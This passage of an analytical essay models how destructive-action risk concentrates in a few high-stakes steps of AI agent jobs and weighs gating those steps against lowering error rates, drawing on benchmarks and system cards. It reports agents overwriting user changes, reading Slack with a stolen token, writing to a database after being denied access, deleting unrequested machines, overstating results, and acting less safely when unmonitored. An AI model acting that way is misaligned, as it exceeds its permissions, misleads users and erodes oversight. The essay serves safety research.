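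Hu and colleagues sort runs into six outcomes that separate harm from task failure. A run without a safety violation is a safe completion, a justified refusal, or "incapable" (the agent failed or refused needlessly). A run with a violation is a harmful completion, a late refusal (the agent recognised the danger only after causing harm), or accidental harm (the agent did damage and failed the task).

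Of the 13 models, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 31.0% of its runs safely. It refused with good reason in 7.7%, was incapable in 14.5%, and committed a violation in about 47%. The researchers' main measure excludes incapable runs so that a model gets no credit for failing to act. By that measure, Opus 4.6 had a violation rate of 54.7%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, at 84.7%. The average rate was only slightly higher on tasks with malicious instructions (70.1%) than on tasks where the agent merely had a risky option (68.3%). It was highest, at 82.5%, where the project contained warnings.

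DeepSeek-V3.2 got further with its tasks than its predecessor, V3, and committed violations more often. It was incapable in 13.8% of its runs, compared with 26.1% for V3, and committed violations in about 69% of all its runs, compared with about 54% for V3.

These percentages don't describe ordinary work, because Hu and colleagues built every task around an unsafe option. If hazards like these came up in one real job in 1,000, an agent that commits a violation in 54.7% of those jobs would do so in about one job in 1,800 overall. The benchmark also has no matching set of tasks without hazards, so it gives no rate of violations for ordinary steps. Violations also include actions that destroy nothing, such as recommending an unsafe command without running it.

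On the benchmark's tasks with malicious instructions, the damage in about a third of the harmful runs came from several coordinated steps rather than one action. In those runs, a single dangerous command may be hard to find. Across all tasks, excluding incapable runs, the rate of this kind of harm varied greatly between models, with 5.7% of runs for Opus 4.6 and 37.6% for DeepSeek-R1.

### Rates in system cards

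Developers publish conditional rates for newer models in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company planted a user's changes in the files an agent was working on and checked whether the agent overwrote them. The largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.83 for leaving the changes alone, compared with 0.88 for the older GPT-5.5. The smaller Terra and Luna scored 0.81 and 0.73. Sol's score fell to 0.44 when a run also had to complete the task correctly. If these scores are shares of runs, Sol overwrote the user's work in about 17% of them and preserved it but failed the task in about 39%.

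OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a wider range of harm. OpenAI gave models tasks in e-mail, messaging, sales and project management software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask the user before acting.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
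|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

OpenAI defines destructive actions narrowly and reports leaks and payments separately. Without the policy, Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions was 13 times its rate of destructive actions, so a calculation that assumes the same error rate for every high-stakes step would be badly wrong for this model.

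The true failure rates behind the zeros in OpenAI's table may be above zero. A model that gets through 300 tasks without a failure could still fail about 1% of the time, and the table does not give the number of tasks. OpenAI also cautions that finding no failures does not show a model to be reliable in other settings.

Conditional rates also depend heavily on how testers set up the situation. Sol overwrote a user's changes in about 17% of runs in one OpenAI test and took a destructive action in 2.9% in the other. In a third test, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet. A small change to the instructions, ruling out internet use more explicitly, reduced this to 2 of 500 runs,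 about a thirtieth of the earlier rate.

### Severe misbehaviour in ordinary work

One experiment in the Astra card used ordinary work rather than a staged hazard. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Sol and Astra each generate a new one. Another model simulated the tools' responses. An automatic monitor then graded each new turn for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

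Astra received a grade of 3 on 34 tasks (0.063%) and Sol on 73 (0.135%). Neither received a 4. Grades of 1 or 2, which cover milder misbehaviour such as overstating how well the work had gone, were far more common. Astra received them on 13.62% of tasks and Sol on 19.46%. Astra had more than 200 mild cases for every severe one, so a general rate of misbehaviour would mostly measure behaviour that does little damage.

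OpenAI describes four of Astra's 34 severe cases. Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. It changed a script so that unreviewed code could go to production, wrote directly to a database after being denied access through the normal route, and gave a scheduled agent more permissions than its job required. Most of these fit the classes of high-stakes step, although the last is a case of weakened security. OpenAI chose the four as illustrations and has not published a breakdown of all 34 by type of step.

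The experiment has weaknesses. The tasks came from the staff of an AI company, and the model that simulated the tools may have made mistakes. In 9.6% of Astra's trajectories, its reasoning showed awareness that this might be a test. A turn can contain many steps, so a rate per turn doesn't show which step caused the problem. The severe cases include actions that did no lasting damage, such as reading Slack messages the agent should not have read.

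### Why incident reports cannot give a share

People reported the agent deletions of 2026 because the damage was severe, so the reports can make s seem close to 100%. At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, for example, a few commands caused the damage. The reports leave out the hundreds of delete commands that an agent handled properly, so they can't be used to estimate how often such commands go wrong. They also leave out the kind of mild errors that made up nearly all of the misbehaviour in OpenAI's simulation.

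Incident reports also over-represent damage that is sudden and easy to trace. People notice a missing database within minutes and can find the command that deleted it in the log. If an agent slowly corrupts a company's records through dozens of small edits, the owner may not notice for months and may never connect the problem with the agent. Counting such damage would lower s, but it is the kind least likely to be reported.

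Some severe cases become public only because a developer looks for them. OpenAI describes one that its monitoring found during its own use of Sol. A user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers on a shared server). When the agent could not find them under the names it had, it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later admitted that unsaved work on one machine might be gone. At a company without such monitoring, the user might only have complained to a colleague.

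### What is known about s

The evidence supports the view that some steps are riskier than others. Sol caused data loss in between 2.9% and 17% of runs where OpenAI had set up an opportunity for it, but showed severe misbehaviour of any kind in only 0.135% of ordinary tasks. The ordinary tasks include any dangerous moments that arose naturally, so the rate in tasks without such moments must be lower still. These figures come from different tests with different graders, and the staged tests were deliberately difficult. Even so, the gap is at least twentyfold, which would be hard to explain if every step carried the same risk.

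However, a gap between tasks does not show how much of the risk within a trajectory falls on high-stakes steps. None of these studies labels high-stakes states in advance and then counts destructive actions at those steps and at the others, so s has not been measured. The frequency of irreversible actions is known for one company's API traffic, and the conditional rates are known for artificial hazards. The rate at steps nobody would think to label is unknown, and the example of the 100-step job shows how strongly s depends on it.

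OpenAI's simulation is close to the right design. Reviewers could label the steps in those tasks without seeing the monitor's grades, and check where the severe cases fell. The estimate would still be rough because severe cases are rare. If 30 of Astra's 34 severe cases fell on labelled steps, the estimate of s would be 88%, but the true value could be from about 73% to 96%. The reviewers would also need to estimate the loss in each case, since grade 3 covers both a deleted cloud folder and a script with too many permissions.

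## How errors compound when risk is uneven

The concentration share s describes how the danger in a job splits between its high-stakes steps and the rest, but not how large the total danger is or how fast it grows as jobs get longer. The uniform model gives both with the formula (1 − p)^n. That formula fitted data on task failure well at first, but less well when researchers looked more closely.

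### A constant hazard for task failure

Most of the data come from METR, a research organisation that tests the length of tasks AI agents can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve that gives an agent's chance of success at each task length. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

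The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a single number could describe each agent's curve. In his model the agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of work, counted in the time a human would need. If T is the time horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

0.5^(t/T).

The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive material. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks. This is the uniform model with minutes in place of steps. Ord attributed this pattern to long tasks consisting of many subtasks, all of which agents must get right because they are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

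The formula implies that an agent's horizon for 80% success should be about a third of its horizon for 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, or a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered that close enough, given how noisy the data were. But Kwa and colleagues put the usual ratio nearer a fifth, which is also below a third and means that agents were failing more often on short tasks than they would under a constant hazard.

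Humans fitted the formula much worse. In METR's data they succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard their success rate would halve with every further 1.5 hours and reach 0.4% at 12 hours, yet they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord's essay gives 6.25% as the prediction for 12 hours, but that is the value for 6 hours, so the gap is wider than he wrote.)

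### A hazard that falls with task length

In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant hazard. He explains why in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. It adds a second number, k, that describes how the hazard changes with time:

0.5^((t/T)^k).

If k is 1, the formula is Ord's original. The hazard rises if k is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, clustering around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The table shows the resulting success rates.

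| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth of the horizon | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Eight times the horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

The last human figure matches METR's data, since 12 hours is eight times the human horizon of 1.5 hours.

A constant hazard is also clearly too pessimistic about longer tasks in real work at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents in October completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under a constant hazard, doubling the task length would have cut the success rate from 46% to 21%, while a k of 0.6 would have cut it to 31%. In March the two success rates were 23% and 13%, where a constant hazard gives 5% for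 the longer tasks and a k of 0.6 gives 11%. The comparison is rough because these are broad bands of estimated task length.

Assuming a constant hazard is too optimistic for short tasks. Under that assumption, an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to 52 seconds. Under a Weibull model with a k of 0.6, that limit falls to about 3 seconds. The 3-second figure is itself very uncertain. Ord reports that METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He prefers the Weibull because he found it more plausible before considering the data, and he concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons. The data are good enough to distinguish a 50% success rate from an 80% one, but assessing the risk of a deleted database requires knowing about failures far rarer than 1%.

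### Mixing easy and hard tasks

The title of Ord's second essay describes a hazard that declines during a task, which suggests that the agent becomes more reliable as it works. METR's curves can't show this directly, because they compare success rates on tasks of different lengths and don't show when in an attempt the agent went wrong.

A falling hazard can appear in such data even if no step becomes safer. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a 10% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The agent then completes 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and about 43% of three-hour tasks. The risk seems to fall from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third, although it is constant within each task. It seems to fall because most attempts at hard tasks fail early, so easy tasks make up a growing share of the successes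 at longer lengths.

Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first essay. He later became convinced that the hazard does fall because k was significantly below 1 for every model. But the models all attempted METR's tasks, and if those tasks vary in difficulty, every model's curve will bend in the same way. Agreement between the models is therefore weak evidence about how agents behave during a task.

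The tasks probably do vary. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relation between human time and difficulty. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. It is more likely that the 30-minute tasks in the collection happen to suit AI than that agents almost never fail between the second minute and the thirtieth. Difficulty also depended heavily on the kind of work at OpenAI, where agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

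Completing 400 steps without an accident would be a reason to worry less about step 401 if agents became more careful as they worked. But if the decline in the accident rate comes from mixing tasks, a delete command at step 401 is as dangerous as it would have been at step 4.

### Two error rates instead of one

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, drop the assumption that every step carries the same risk. They write about tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time, rather than agents' actions. They dispute a common argument that long outputs must go wrong. Language models write coherent texts of several pages, but if each token had a 1% chance of being an error, only 37% of 100-token outputs would be free of errors, and the share would be far lower for longer outputs.

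Their answer is that only a few "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, depend on distant context and are hard to get right. Grammar and the preceding words largely determine the rest. For an output of n tokens, m of them key, the chance that everything is correct is about

(1 − e_key)^m × (1 − e_non)^(n − m),

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non is the much lower rate on the others, which they expect to approach zero as context accumulates. Reliability then depends mainly on how m grows with n, and the paper distinguishes three possibilities:

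- If m grows with the logarithm of n, success falls as a power of n. Each doubling of the length cuts it by the same proportion.
- If m grows with the square root of n, success falls faster than that, but still more slowly than in the uniform model.
- If m stops growing at some maximum, success stops falling as well. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that even a book-length argument may need only a limited number of critical decisions.

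There is little evidence for these growth patterns. The studies the paper cites find that between 5% and 10% of tokens are key, and the paper describes this fraction as stable. But if 9% of tokens are key at every length, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length, and success again falls exponentially, though more slowly. With a 1% error rate on key tokens, 40% of 1,000-token outputs would be correct, but only about 0.01% of 10,000-token outputs. To support a maximum number of key tokens, the paper cites a method that compresses a model's context by 99% with little loss of accuracy. That result shows how little of the earlier text a model needs to keep, but it doesn't measure how many critical decisions a longer text contains.

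Arbuzov and colleagues also admit that nobody has measured m and the two error rates together on one benchmark. Their three curves therefore illustrate what might happen and are not fitted to data. The formula is easy to apply to agents by replacing key tokens with high-stakes steps, but the numbers for tokens do not carry over.

### Success rates do not measure destruction

None of this work counts destructive actions. A wrong token in a paragraph usually destroys nothing. METR records whether an agent completed its task, so an agent that gives up harmlessly counts as a failure, while one that wiped a production table on its way to a correct bug fix, as in the Replit reconstruction, could count as a success.

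METR's tasks also contain few high-stakes steps. Nathan Witkin's critique of the benchmark, *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own caveat that very few of its tasks are "punishing". Since few of the tasks punish mistakes, an agent's record on them is weak evidence of how it would handle high-stakes steps.

Ord's model multiplies the success probabilities of subtasks, which assumes that a single failure ruins the whole attempt. That assumption is often false for task failure, since agents can correct most ordinary errors, but it fits destructive actions better because they are hard to undo.

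### Adding up unequal risks

The general formula lets every step have its own conditional error rate, p_1 for the first step, p_2 for the second and so on. The chance of finishing all n steps without a destructive action is

(1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n).

This formula holds even if the steps are not independent, because each p_i is the chance of a destructive action given that none has happened before. The uniform model is the special case in which all the p_i are equal.

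When the p_i are small, the risk of at least one destructive action is close to their sum. Take two steps with risks of 1% and 2%. The chance that neither is destructive is 0.99 × 0.98 = 97.02%, so the risk is 2.98%, slightly below the sum of 3%. The sum is too high because it applies the second risk to every run, although only 99% of runs reach the second step unharmed. The error grows with the total. A hundred steps at 1% each add up to 100%, but the actual risk is 63%.

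For the rates that concern us, the sum is accurate enough and easier to reason with, because each step adds its own p_i to the total.

### An example with 500 steps

In an invented example, an agent takes 500 steps, of which 4 are high-stakes. It acts destructively at 1% of high-stakes steps and at 0.001% of routine ones. The 4 high-stakes steps add 4% to the sum of per-step risks and the 496 routine steps add 0.496%, so the concentration share s is 89%. The product formula gives a total risk of 4.42%.

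If the same hazard is spread evenly, each step has a risk of about 0.009%, and the total risk is 4.40%. If it is all in a single step, the total risk is 4.50%, the full sum of the hazard. Unevenness therefore raises the total only slightly, because for a given sum, the total risk is lowest when every step is equally risky.

Differences between jobs have the opposite effect. Suppose half the jobs have no high-stakes steps and the other half have eight, so the average is still four. The average risk falls to 4.34%, because more of the errors occur in runs that have already gone wrong. But the risk is 0.5% for the first kind of job and 8.2% for the second, so a company that knew only the average would be badly prepared for both.

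A uniform model fitted to the original job would predict that job's total risk almost exactly, so the mistake of assuming uniform risk would show only when the job changed.

| Job | Risk with uneven steps | Risk in the uniform model |
|---|---|---|
| Original job of 500 steps | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 500 more routine steps | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| 4 more high-stakes steps | 8.2% | 4.4% |

The uniform model greatly overstates the danger of reading source code and greatly understates the danger of deletions in production. It implies that another 500 steps of reading nearly double the risk, while four more deletions barely change it. If risk is this uneven, limiting the number of steps would be a poor safety measure because it would mostly cut reading and testing, and some of that reading may prevent later errors.

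### Longer jobs and the number of high-stakes steps

Length does matter if longer jobs contain more high-stakes steps. The next table extends the invented job from 500 steps to 5,000 and leaves both error rates unchanged. It applies the three growth patterns from Arbuzov and colleagues to the number of high-stakes steps, plus growth in proportion to length.

| How m grows with n | m at 5,000 steps | Risk | Concentration share s |
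|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at its maximum | 4 | 8.6% | 44% |
| With the logarithm | 5 | 9.5% | 50% |
| With the square root | 13 | 16.5% | 72% |
| In proportion | 40 | 36.3% | 89% |

If m grows in proportion to n, the uniform model correctly predicts the effect of length. It gives 36.2% for 5,000 steps, nearly the same as the last row. Any long stretch of work then contains its usual number of dangerous moments, so their uneven placement within it matters little.

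The first row is the safest, but it fits poorly with the thesis that risk concentrates in a few steps. If m stays at 4 while the job grows, the small risks of the routine steps add up and eventually make up more than half of the total. The share s therefore stays high in long jobs only if m grows about as fast as n, or if routine steps carry even less risk than the example assumes.

The pattern probably depends on the work. An agent that fixes one bug may explore the code for 100 steps or 1,000 and still submit a single change. An agent that pays invoices makes one payment per invoice, so twice as many invoices means twice as many high-stakes steps. Running a company's servers seems more like paying invoices, since every week brings new deployments and new files to clean up. No published study has measured how m grows.

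The question has become more pressing because agents can now do much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that these horizons double about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about one hour. These horizons measure human working time, not an agent's steps, so they can only illustrate how m might grow.

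Suppose a job contains one high-stakes step for every hour of human work, and the agent acts destructively at 1% of them. A one-hour job then has a 1% risk of a destructive action, and a 27-hour job has a 24% risk. If the number of high-stakes steps grew with the square root of job length instead, the 27-hour job's risk would be about 5%, and if the number did not grow at all, the risk would still be 1%. If the number grows in proportion to length and users give agents jobs as long as the horizon allows, the error rate at high-stakes steps would have to halve every 3.6 months, a tenfold reduction each year, just to keep the risk per job constant.

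Such a fast improvement is possible. In the web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Ord points out that dividing the hazard at all times by some factor multiplies every horizon by the same factor. METR had found that the 50% and 80% horizons were doubling at almost the same rate, which suggests that the hazard of task failure was halving at that rate. If destructive errors also became rarer at that rate, the risk of a destructive error in a horizon-length job would stay constant as the jobs got longer.

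Safety violations do not necessarily become rarer as agents get better at their tasks. In the SABER benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.2 got further with its tasks than V3 but committed more safety violations. In OpenAI's replay of its employees' tasks, however, the newer Astra showed severe misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. Neither comparison covers enough models to establish a trend.

A job can also carry a higher total risk without carrying a higher risk per hour of work. If the number of high-stakes steps grows in proportion to job length, one 27-hour job contains as many of them as 27 one-hour jobs. The long job is more dangerous mainly if nobody checks the agent's work along the way. A person who assigns 27 short jobs has 26 chances to notice a problem before the next one starts.

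### Unequal losses

So far every destructive action has counted the same. To include severity, multiply each step's error rate by the loss that an error there would cause, L_i, and add up the results:

expected loss = p_1 × L_1 + p_2 × L_2 + … + p_n × L_n.

In the 500-step example, suppose an error at a high-stakes step causes 100 times as much loss as one at a routine step. The four high-stakes steps, which make up 89% of the hazard, then account for 99.9% of the expected loss. The loss can also be uneven among those four. If three are e-mails that could each cost $1,000 and the fourth is a deletion that could cost $1 million, the deletion accounts for 99.7% of the four steps' expected loss, even though their error rates are identical.

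The factor of 100 is an assumption, and it may overstate how much of the risk concentrates in high-stakes steps. The error rates in the example refer to destructive actions, which are by definition serious at any step. Slowly corrupting a company's records through routine edits could do more harm than deleting a database that an engineer restores the same afternoon. If errors at routine steps caused ten times the loss of errors at high-stakes steps, the four high-stakes steps would account for only 45% of the expected loss. The result depends as much on the losses as on the error rates, and there is even less data about the losses.

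### One false belief, several errors

An agent's errors often share a cause. If it mistakes the live system for a test environment, every delete command it issues may be wrong for the same reason. Arbuzov and colleagues describe a similar pattern in text, where a model that gets one key token wrong continues fluently from the mistake, so errors cluster.

Suppose the agent errs at each of the same four high-stakes steps in 1% of runs. The table compares three ways those errors could be related, for 1,000 runs.

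| How the errors are related | Runs with at least one error | Total errors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 39 | 40 |
| False belief in 2% of runs, causing an error at half of the steps | 19 | 40 |
| False belief in 1% of runs, causing an error at every step | 10 | 40 |

The expected number of errors is the same in every row because it is the sum of the individual chances of error, however the errors are related. The chance of at least one error falls as errors cluster in the same runs. A company that counts runs with at least one error would therefore think the last agent is four times as safe as the first, although both make the same number of destructive errors on average.

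Clustering also changes which steps are hazardous. The p_i in the product formula apply only to runs without an earlier destructive action. In the last row, a run that gets through its first high-stakes step safely can't contain the false belief, so all the hazard is at the first of the four steps. Adding up error rates measured separately at each step would give 4%, four times the true chance of a bad run.

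Whether clustered errors do more or less damage depends on what they destroy. Deleting the same database twice is no worse than deleting it once. But when the agent at DataTalks.Club destroyed a production database together with its automatic snapshots, the combined loss was much greater than the two losses would have been separately. Losing only the snapshots would have done the site almost no harm, and if only the database had been lost, the site could have restored it from a snapshot.

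## Gating a few steps compared with lowering every error rate

A company can make destructive actions rarer by putting a gate in front of the high-stakes steps or by using an agent that makes fewer errors at every step. A gate is a check that an action must pass before it runs, and it may be a person, a second model or a fixed rule.

### The break-even condition

A gate at the high-stakes steps can only remove hazard that lies in those steps, which is the share s of the total. Some of that hazard never reaches the gate, for example because the agent deletes files through a script that the gate does not read. The coverage, g, is the fraction of the high-stakes hazard that does reach it. The catch rate, c, is the fraction of destructive actions reaching the gate that it stops. A gate therefore removes about

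s × g × c

of the total hazard. Cutting every error rate by a fraction r removes r of it, so the gate is the better choice when

s × g × c > r.

Since g and c can't exceed 1, a gate can never remove more than a fraction s of the risk. In the hypothetical 500-step job, s is about 0.89 and the risk without a gate is 4.42%. The table shows how much different measures reduce that risk.

| Measure | Risk per job |
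|---|---|
| None | 4.42% |
| Halve the error rates at routine steps only | 4.18% |
| Gate with 60% coverage and an 80% catch rate | 2.55% |
| Halve every error rate | 2.23% |
| Gate with full coverage and an 80% catch rate | 1.29% |
| Perfect gate | 0.49% |

To match the gate with full coverage and an 80% catch rate, a developer would have to cut every error rate by a factor of about 3.5. But the advantage disappears if too much of the hazard bypasses the gate. With the same catch rate, the gate reduces risk more than halving every error rate does only if its coverage is above 70%.

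Halving error rates only on routine steps barely reduces the risk of destructive actions. An agent's overall error rate mostly reflects harmless mistakes, so it can fall a long way without making deletions any safer.

Averaging over steps can also hide how many runs include harm. In *G-CARB*, Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) tuned one gate to limit the proportion of an agent's actions that were harmful. The gate met its limit, but in three of the four settings they report, harm occurred in as many runs as with no gate (13.3% of runs in two settings and 22.5% in the third). If every 20-step run contained one harmful action, only 5% of actions would be harmful.

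The case for gating a few steps depends on five premises:

- The hazard is concentrated in those steps.
- Someone can recognise them beforehand.
- A check there stops most destructive actions.
- Checking a few steps is cheap.
- The gate does not make the agent or its user less careful elsewhere.

### Harm that builds up over many steps

The most serious objection to gating is that harm may not come from a single dangerous step. An agent can rely on a misleading document or drift away from the user's goal while each of its actions looks reasonable.

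Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, provide the best evidence for this objection. They tested 12 agents on 1,072 simulated scenarios in which another model pressured the agent to continue. A judge model rated 47.1% of runs unsafe on average. The rate was highest for failures that develop during a task: 77.9% for misleading context, 71.5% for instability over long tasks and 67.7% for objective drift. Agents did better where the boundary was clear, as in scenarios about unauthorised decisions or gaining extra permissions, although the rate for executing dangerous actions was also close to 60%. Jia and colleagues conclude that safeguards must govern how an agent understands its task as well as restrict what it may do.

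A failure that develops gradually can still cause its harm in one step. In one of their scenarios, an agent reviews a building permit whose summary says that all inspections passed, while the records show that a fire-safety inspection is still pending. The agent opens the records, wrongly reports no discrepancy, and moves the permit to final closeout. The mistake took three turns to develop, but only the last action changed the permit. A gate that compared this action with the inspection records could have prevented the closeout.

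Many of the benchmark's failures follow this pattern. Jia and colleagues used a judge that read each whole run and a program that checked whether the agent had called a forbidden tool. The two methods agreed in roughly 81% to 85% of runs, depending on the judge. These figures overstate the support for gating, because the researchers built forbidden tools into the scenarios, and harm in real work may not depend so neatly on one tool. The judges also tended to find more unsafe runs than the program did in scenarios about human supervision, so some of the unsafe behaviour never involved a forbidden call.

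Like the tasks in the SABER benchmark, these scenarios were meant to provoke failure, so the rates don't describe ordinary work. "Unsafe" also includes mild cases, such as recommending expensive headsets to a user who wanted cheap ones, which was the forbidden action in one example of objective drift. However, the main test allowed only four turns, and unsafe rates may be higher on longer tasks. When the researchers allowed ten turns on a smaller set of scenarios, the unsafe rate for long-task instability rose from 62.9% to 80.0%.

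Leaks often take several steps too. Yu and colleagues describe an agent that reads a private certificate, copies part of it into a note and later e-mails the note to an outsider. A gate that checks only the e-mail would let it through. Their gate traces the data in a proposed action back to earlier steps, and in artificial test cases it stopped every leak without blocking harmless work. When they removed the information linking the steps, the gate worked no better than having no gate.

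Human reviewers may find violations that depend on several intermediate steps harder to see. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports that an automatic gate reduced executed unsafe effects by about 40 percentage points without human help, but a design meant to help reviewers brought no improvement on these multi-step violations. Only 20 people used each version of the interface, so the finding about reviewers is tentative.

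Some harm has no decisive last step. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes how an institution that keeps relying on similar AI recommendations may reinforce a bias across many cases. An agent that slowly corrupts a company's records does similar harm. The objection holds for this kind of harm, which lowers s and which no gate on single actions can catch. If it made up half of the total hazard, a gate with full coverage and an 80% catch rate would remove 40% of the total, less than halving every error rate would.

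### Recognising dangerous steps beforehand

Gating a few steps also requires identifying which steps to check. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, suggests that this is difficult. The best guardrail classified 79.9% of single actions correctly, but guardrails did much worse on actions from runs where the danger depended on the state of the system. They also tended to fail on the same hazards as the agents.

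But choosing which steps to check is easier than judging whether they are safe. A gate can select every delete command because deletion could do harm, and the check can then establish what the command would delete. A company can therefore select steps broadly, which catches more of the dangerous ones but requires more checks. This works less well for actions that almost never look dangerous. To cover the Replit case, in which an ordinary test run wiped production records, the gate would have to select test runs too.

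In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of broad selection. Without checks, 32.8% of simulated runs contained a severely harmful error. Checking only the 42% of actions that change something reduced this to 15.5%, and checking every action reduced it no further. This is because the simulation assumed that read-only actions could not cause severe harm, which excludes leaks through web requests. Checking every action did reduce task failure, raising the success rate from 43.8% when only changes were checked to 58.8%, because the extra checks prevented ordinary mistakes.

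### Whether a check stops the action

A check is of little use if it repeats the agent's mistake. If an agent mistakes a live database for a test copy and describes it that way when requesting approval to delete it, a reviewer who relies on that description will approve the deletion. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) identifies this as the most dangerous situation, in which people defer to a wrong AI output and their errors become correlated with the AI's.

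A gate can avoid this by using information that doesn't come from the agent, such as the cloud provider's record of which system a database belongs to. A gate can also work without judging the action, by running a reversible change in an isolated copy first or refusing any deletion until a backup exists.

Zhang and colleagues found that the type of check mattered a great deal in their simulation. Using isolated trials for reversible changes and human approval for the most serious irreversible ones, alongside ordinary verification, reduced the share of runs with severe harm from 15.5% to 7.0% at the same computing cost. But they assumed that verification leaves 42% of errors in place, isolated trials 15% and human approval 4%. When they made every check half as effective, severe harm rose to 21.0%. The argument for gating therefore depends heavily on how many errors the checks catch in practice,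 and on whether an error earlier in the job leaves signs that the gate can detect.

### The cost of checking

Even if each 500-step job needs only four checks, a person who supervises 50 such jobs a day would have to make 200. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When this reviewer had to check all 125 actions in a test set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64% of actions, the share of dangerous ones that got through fell to 42%, even though some of them skipped review.

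The result depends on the assumed rate of fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people. If reviewers do tire in roughly this way, fatigue is a reason to check fewer steps, because approving hundreds of harmless commands would use up the attention reviewers need for the dangerous one.

Automatic gates are cheaper. Anthropic says the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode uses a small number of extra tokens per tool call, and the company no longer charges users on most of its subscription plans for them. When the classifier raises a false alarm, the agent has to find a different route or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

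People also switch off gates that annoy them. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. If those sessions were as dangerous as the rest, prompts could cover at most 75% of the hazard. With an 80% catch rate in the other sessions, the average risk in the 500-step example would be 2.07%, only slightly lower than the risk from halving every error rate.

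### Care outside the gate

An agent might rely on the gate for safety and become careless at other steps. The closest evidence comes from teams of agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases detected was 59 percentage points lower when a manager and eight coders built the program than when one agent did. The teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix the problems they found. Adding reviewers did not reliably help. But each coder was responsible for only one part of the program, which is different from one agent knowing that a gate exists.

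In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) rewrote test scenarios so that nobody could review or stop an action before it took effect. In 45 of the 86 cases where an agent had acted safely in the original scenario, it acted unsafely in the rewritten one. In one scenario, agents that had held back from sharing customer data with outsiders sent it once the user had approved the sharing in advance and become unavailable. These agents did not make up for the missing check with extra care, which weakens the objection that gates make agents careless. It also means that gaps in coverage are dangerous. The test looked only at the agent's next action, so it doesn't show how a gate affects behaviour over a whole job.

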